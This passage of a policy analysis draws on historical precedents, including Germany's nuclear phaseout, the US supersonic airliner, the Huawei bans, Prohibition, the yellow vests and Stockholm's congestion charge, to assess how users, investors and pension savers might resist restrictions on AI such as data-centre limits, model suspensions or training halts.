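Germany's nuclear exit began with a 2002 agreement between the government and the utilities on how much more electricity the plants could produce, equivalent to 32 years of operation. A new government gave the utilities additional production rights in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Germany settles with utilities over nuclear phaseout* (Nuclear News, 2021) reports that eight units closed immediately and that by May the government had a plan to close the rest by 2022.

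In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the utilities were entitled to compensation for the nuclear phaseout, though they did not get their plants back. E.ON said it had lost €8 billion, Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion and analysts put RWE's claim at €6 billion, according to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute* (2016). The government offered up to €1 billion in a 2018 law, which the court found inadequate, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*.

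The final settlement, in 2021, was about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, and all four dropped their legal cases, according to Clean Energy Wire. The three companies with known claims got about an eighth of what they had asked for. In a separate case, the court struck down a tax on nuclear fuel that had raised nearly €6.3 billion, according to Energia.gr. Refunding the tax cost the government more than twice as much as the settlement.

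The American supersonic airliner had the kind of official support that AI has now. The federal government was paying most of the development costs, and supporters warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation if only Britain, France and the Soviet Union built such aircraft. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. In March 1971 the House voted narrowly to end the funding, and the Senate did the same by 51 votes to 46. Two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it.

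The predicted loss of leadership did not happen. Britain and France built Concorde, but only their own national airlines flew it, and Boeing dominated the market for ordinary jets. The United States lost little by stopping alone. That counts against the assumption that a country always suffers badly for leaving a race, although the American ban on supersonic flight over land also reduced Concorde's chances. The comparison with AI is limited, because an AI system may help to design its successor, which an airliner can't do.

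Strategic concerns led Britain to restrict the Chinese company Huawei. In January 2020 the government let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the equipment in parts of Britain's 5G networks. Six months later, after the United States had cut Huawei off from important chip technology, the government banned operators from buying its 5G equipment from the end of the year. Ministers estimated that the decisions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Mobile operators warned that phone service would be lost if they had to remove the equipment quickly. BT asked for at least five years to remove it, and ideally seven, and the government gave operators seven.

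The United States paid its small carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion at first, but the approved costs came to almost $5 billion, and lawmakers did not cover the rest until December 2024. Some rural carriers spent years with equipment they had to remove and could not afford to replace.

### Prohibition and the yellow vests

Before the First World War, taxes on alcohol provided around a third of American federal revenue, which was a major obstacle to a ban. The income tax introduced in 1913 removed that obstacle by giving the government another source of revenue. The war also discredited the brewers, many of whom had German names. They received no compensation when their main product became illegal in 1920.

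During Prohibition, drinkers found illegal supplies. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to between 60 and 70 per cent within a few years. Repeal followed in 1933, when the Depression had reduced income-tax receipts and governments wanted the alcohol taxes back. Pierre du Pont, whose family founded the chemical company DuPont, helped fund the repeal campaign and hoped that alcohol taxes would replace the income tax.

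France's proposed fuel-tax rise was much smaller. It would have added 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel from January 2019, or €65 a year for someone who used 1,000 litres. But fuel prices had already risen, many people in small towns had no practical alternative to driving, and most of the money would have gone into the general budget. About 280,000 people joined the first day of protests on 17 November 2018. The government suspended the increase on 4 December and abandoned it the next day, then announced roughly €10 billion in other support for household incomes.

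Returning the carbon tax revenue to households might not have been enough. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), by Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre, reports a survey of French adults taken after the protests began. Most rejected a carbon tax even when told the revenue would be shared equally among all adults, and many overestimated how much they would lose. AI users could likewise doubt a government's promise to compensate them.

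These two cases suggest that users resist most when a restriction takes away something they use often and leaves no legal alternative. A data-centre limit does not currently take any service away from users. Suspending one chatbot would take a service away but leave its rivals available, while suspending all of them would be closer to Prohibition. People could then run downloadable models on their own computers, as Americans made gin at home.

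### How Stockholm came to like its congestion charge

Stockholm's congestion charge is the best-documented case of the public changing its mind. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to charge drivers. The Green Party then demanded a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and the mayor's party agreed. Four centre-right parties campaigned against the charge, and 39 per cent of newspaper articles about it were negative, while 3 per cent were positive, according to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014).

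The trial began in January 2006. Drivers paid about €1 to €2 each time they crossed a boundary around the inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent, and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent. The government suspended the charge before a referendum in September, in which 53 per cent of the city's voters chose to keep it. The Social Democrats lost power on the same day, and their opponents, who had promised to respect the result, brought the charge back in 2007.

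Eliasson compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

| Survey | Stage | In favour, excluding the undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | After the decision to hold a trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | After the permanent charge began | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent charge | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent charge | 68% |

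The surveys covered slightly different areas, but this makes little difference. Where Eliasson could compare them, support was only 3 points higher in the city than in the whole county.

The evidence counts against the usual explanation, that support rose because people saw the traffic improve. The share who believed in the benefits rose only modestly in 2006 and was back to about its 2004 level by 2011, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

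Self-interest doesn't explain the change much better. Drivers who paid often were always less favourable than people without cars, but their support also rose, from 15 to 53 per cent. Before the trial, support had dropped most among people who would seldom or never pay. Some drivers may have found the charge less disruptive than they had feared, but that can't explain the change among people who didn't drive.

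Another possible explanation is status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists. Before the trial, people compared a new charge with free roads, but afterwards they compared the present system with a return to worse traffic. Eliasson thinks people also came to understand the issue differently. During the campaign, both sides made it a moral argument about cars, the environment and a broken promise. The referendum then gave the charge democratic legitimacy, and the centre-right parties agreed to spend the revenue on a new bypass. This reassured drivers and left politicians arguing about prices and road-building. Eliasson thinks this explanation fits the surveys best, but says that no single explanation is conclusive.

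People also misjudged their own reactions. They did not notice about three-quarters of their own reduction in car trips. Between 2005 and 2006, the share intending to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points, but in 2007 only 13 per cent remembered becoming more positive that year. If AI users are similar, a survey that asks how they would cope without a model may not predict what they would think after six months without it.

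In Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, support for the congestion charge was 27 per cent just before it began in 2013. Support rose afterwards, but 55 per cent voted to abolish the charge in a 2014 referendum, according to Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*. Politicians kept it because it helped to pay for a large package of transport projects. They raised it in 2015 to bring in more money, and support had fallen by 2016. Gothenburg had less congestion and poorer public transport than Stockholm, and the package's main project, a railway tunnel, had an estimated benefit–cost ratio of only 0.45. Support for congestion charging also fell slightly after later revisions of the Swedish systems, according to *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*.

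Public opinion on New York's congestion charge, which began in January 2025, is mixed. A Siena College poll the month before found 32 per cent support in the city, according to Partnership for New York City (2025), a business group that backs the charge. By March, 42 per cent of the city's voters wanted to keep it and 35 per cent wanted to end it, Mass Transit's *NY* (2025) reports. But statewide, voters still preferred to end it by 44 to 37 per cent that summer, according to Siena College (2025).

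A six-month halt to AI training could affect users in a similar way. They would keep their existing models and might find that life went on as before, and status quo bias would then make them more likely to support the halt. The same bias makes people resist losing a model they already use, so suspending one should be harder than delaying the next. A trial would reassure investors less, because share prices would fall at the start and stay low for as long as investors expected the halt to become permanent.

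### Pension savers and stranded oil

Climate policy is the closest comparison for pensions, because it threatens the value of companies that many savers own. An asset is stranded when policy or technology destroys the profits that investors expected from it. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022), by Semieniuk, Holden and eight co-authors, estimates who would bear these losses.

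They calculated the profits that investors would expect from each of 43,439 oil and gas sites if climate policy stayed as it was. They then recalculated those profits assuming that the European Union and East Asian countries would meet their net-zero targets. The difference over 15 years, discounted at 6 per cent a year, came to $1.4 trillion. To find out who would lose that money, they traced the loss from each site to the company that owned it, then through a network of 1.8 million companies to the final owners.

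Governments bore 34 per cent of the losses, partly through state oil companies, and private individuals bore more than half. Pension funds directly held about $90 billion of the losses, or 6 per cent. Asset managers held more on behalf of pension savers, but the data did not show how much. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had 39 per cent of the losses when they were counted by where the oil and gas was located, but 56 per cent when they were counted by final owner.

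In the United States, the richest tenth of households bore about 82 per cent of the loss, but their share amounted to only 0.4 per cent of their wealth. The study predicts that such owners may lobby for bailouts, but it did not measure whether they had.

Pension funds' record on oil is evidence against the idea that savers defend the companies they own. In 2021 CalPERS and New York State's common fund helped an activist investor, Engine No. 1, win three seats on ExxonMobil's board after the investor criticised the company's plans for a low-carbon economy. Other funds sold their oil shares. That year Texas legislators defended the industry by passing a law to stop the state's pension funds from using financial companies that "boycott" energy companies, and some pension managers objected to the restrictions on their choices. Examples of savers campaigning against climate rules to protect their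 pensions are hard to find.

AI could still produce a stronger reaction, because the sums are larger. A 30 per cent fall in AI shares would cost American state and local pension funds alone between $173 billion and $212 billion, about twice the direct loss for pension funds worldwide in the oil study. The oil figure is based on a plausible change in policy, however, whereas the 30 per cent fall is only an illustration.

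### Ways to reduce resistance

Compensation can go to companies, workers or places. Germany's 2020 law on ending coal power by 2038 set aside €4.35 billion for the companies RWE and LEAG, but up to €40 billion for the mining regions. Voters in those regions could block the policy in a way that shareholders could not. A 2004 US law ended quotas that had limited who could grow tobacco and had kept its price up. It promised quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years, funded by cigarette makers. The law did not itself restrict smoking, but farmers had less to lose when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco five years later, which may have made that vote easier.

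A data-centre limit is the easiest AI restriction to compensate people for. Compensation for a year's delay to New York's $10 billion of halted projects would cost about $1 billion on the earlier estimate, and a state could pay less by helping only host towns that lose tax revenue. American law might not require any compensation, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to it.

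Compensation for a training halt would cost far more. At Germany's rate of an eighth of the claimed loss, the $136 billion fall in Anthropic's value in the earlier example would mean paying $17 billion for one company, and most of that taxpayer money would go to rich shareholders. Semieniuk and Holden also warn that investors who expect a bailout may keep putting money into assets that policy will strand. Investors in AI chips could do the same.

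Phasing in a restriction gives businesses time to adapt, but it also gives opponents more time to fight it. DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, and British operators kept their Huawei equipment for years. But Germany's nuclear exit was slow enough for a new government to reverse it in 2010, and the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties six days before they were due to start. France had phased in its carbon tax through yearly increases since 2014, and each increase gave drivers another occasion to protest.

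The table applies these methods to three kinds of AI restriction.

| Method | Data-centre limit | Suspension of a model | Halt to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Affordable, especially for host towns | Refunds for subscribers; costly for large business customers | Very expensive, mostly for shareholders |
| Phasing | Exempt projects already under construction | Six months' notice, unless the danger is urgent | Of little use if developers rush to train first |
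| Trial period | Practical; a pause of 6 to 12 months | Possible, but businesses may leave for good | Possible if rivals also stop |
| Substitutes | Sites elsewhere, more efficient chips | Older or competing models | Existing models |
| Joint action | Prevents states from undercutting each other | Stops users from getting access through another country | Probably essential for a long halt |

The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent for joint action. Its members set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs, and the treaty protected companies in each country from competitors that might otherwise have kept selling them. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, much as a few companies now make most advanced AI chips, although no government thought that CFCs would decide a war.

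### Products that stood still

Seven cases chosen with hindsight can suggest what to look for, but they can't establish what would happen to AI. Several of the restrictions also depended on unplanned events. German nuclear plants would probably have run longer if the Fukushima accident hadn't happened, and Stockholm might never have held its trial without the Green Party's few seats.

The products also changed slowly. Refrigerators had relied on CFCs for decades before the treaty, so governments could negotiate for years without their draft rules going out of date. AI developers release better models every few months. Users of a suspended model might therefore find a better substitute within the year, unlike drinkers under Prohibition. A restriction phased in over seven years, like Britain's on Huawei, might cover only obsolete systems by the time it took full effect.

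Governments that halted training would also have to keep lowering the legal limit on computing power, because the amount needed for a given ability falls every year. Each reduction would restrict smaller companies and universities that the original halt had left alone.
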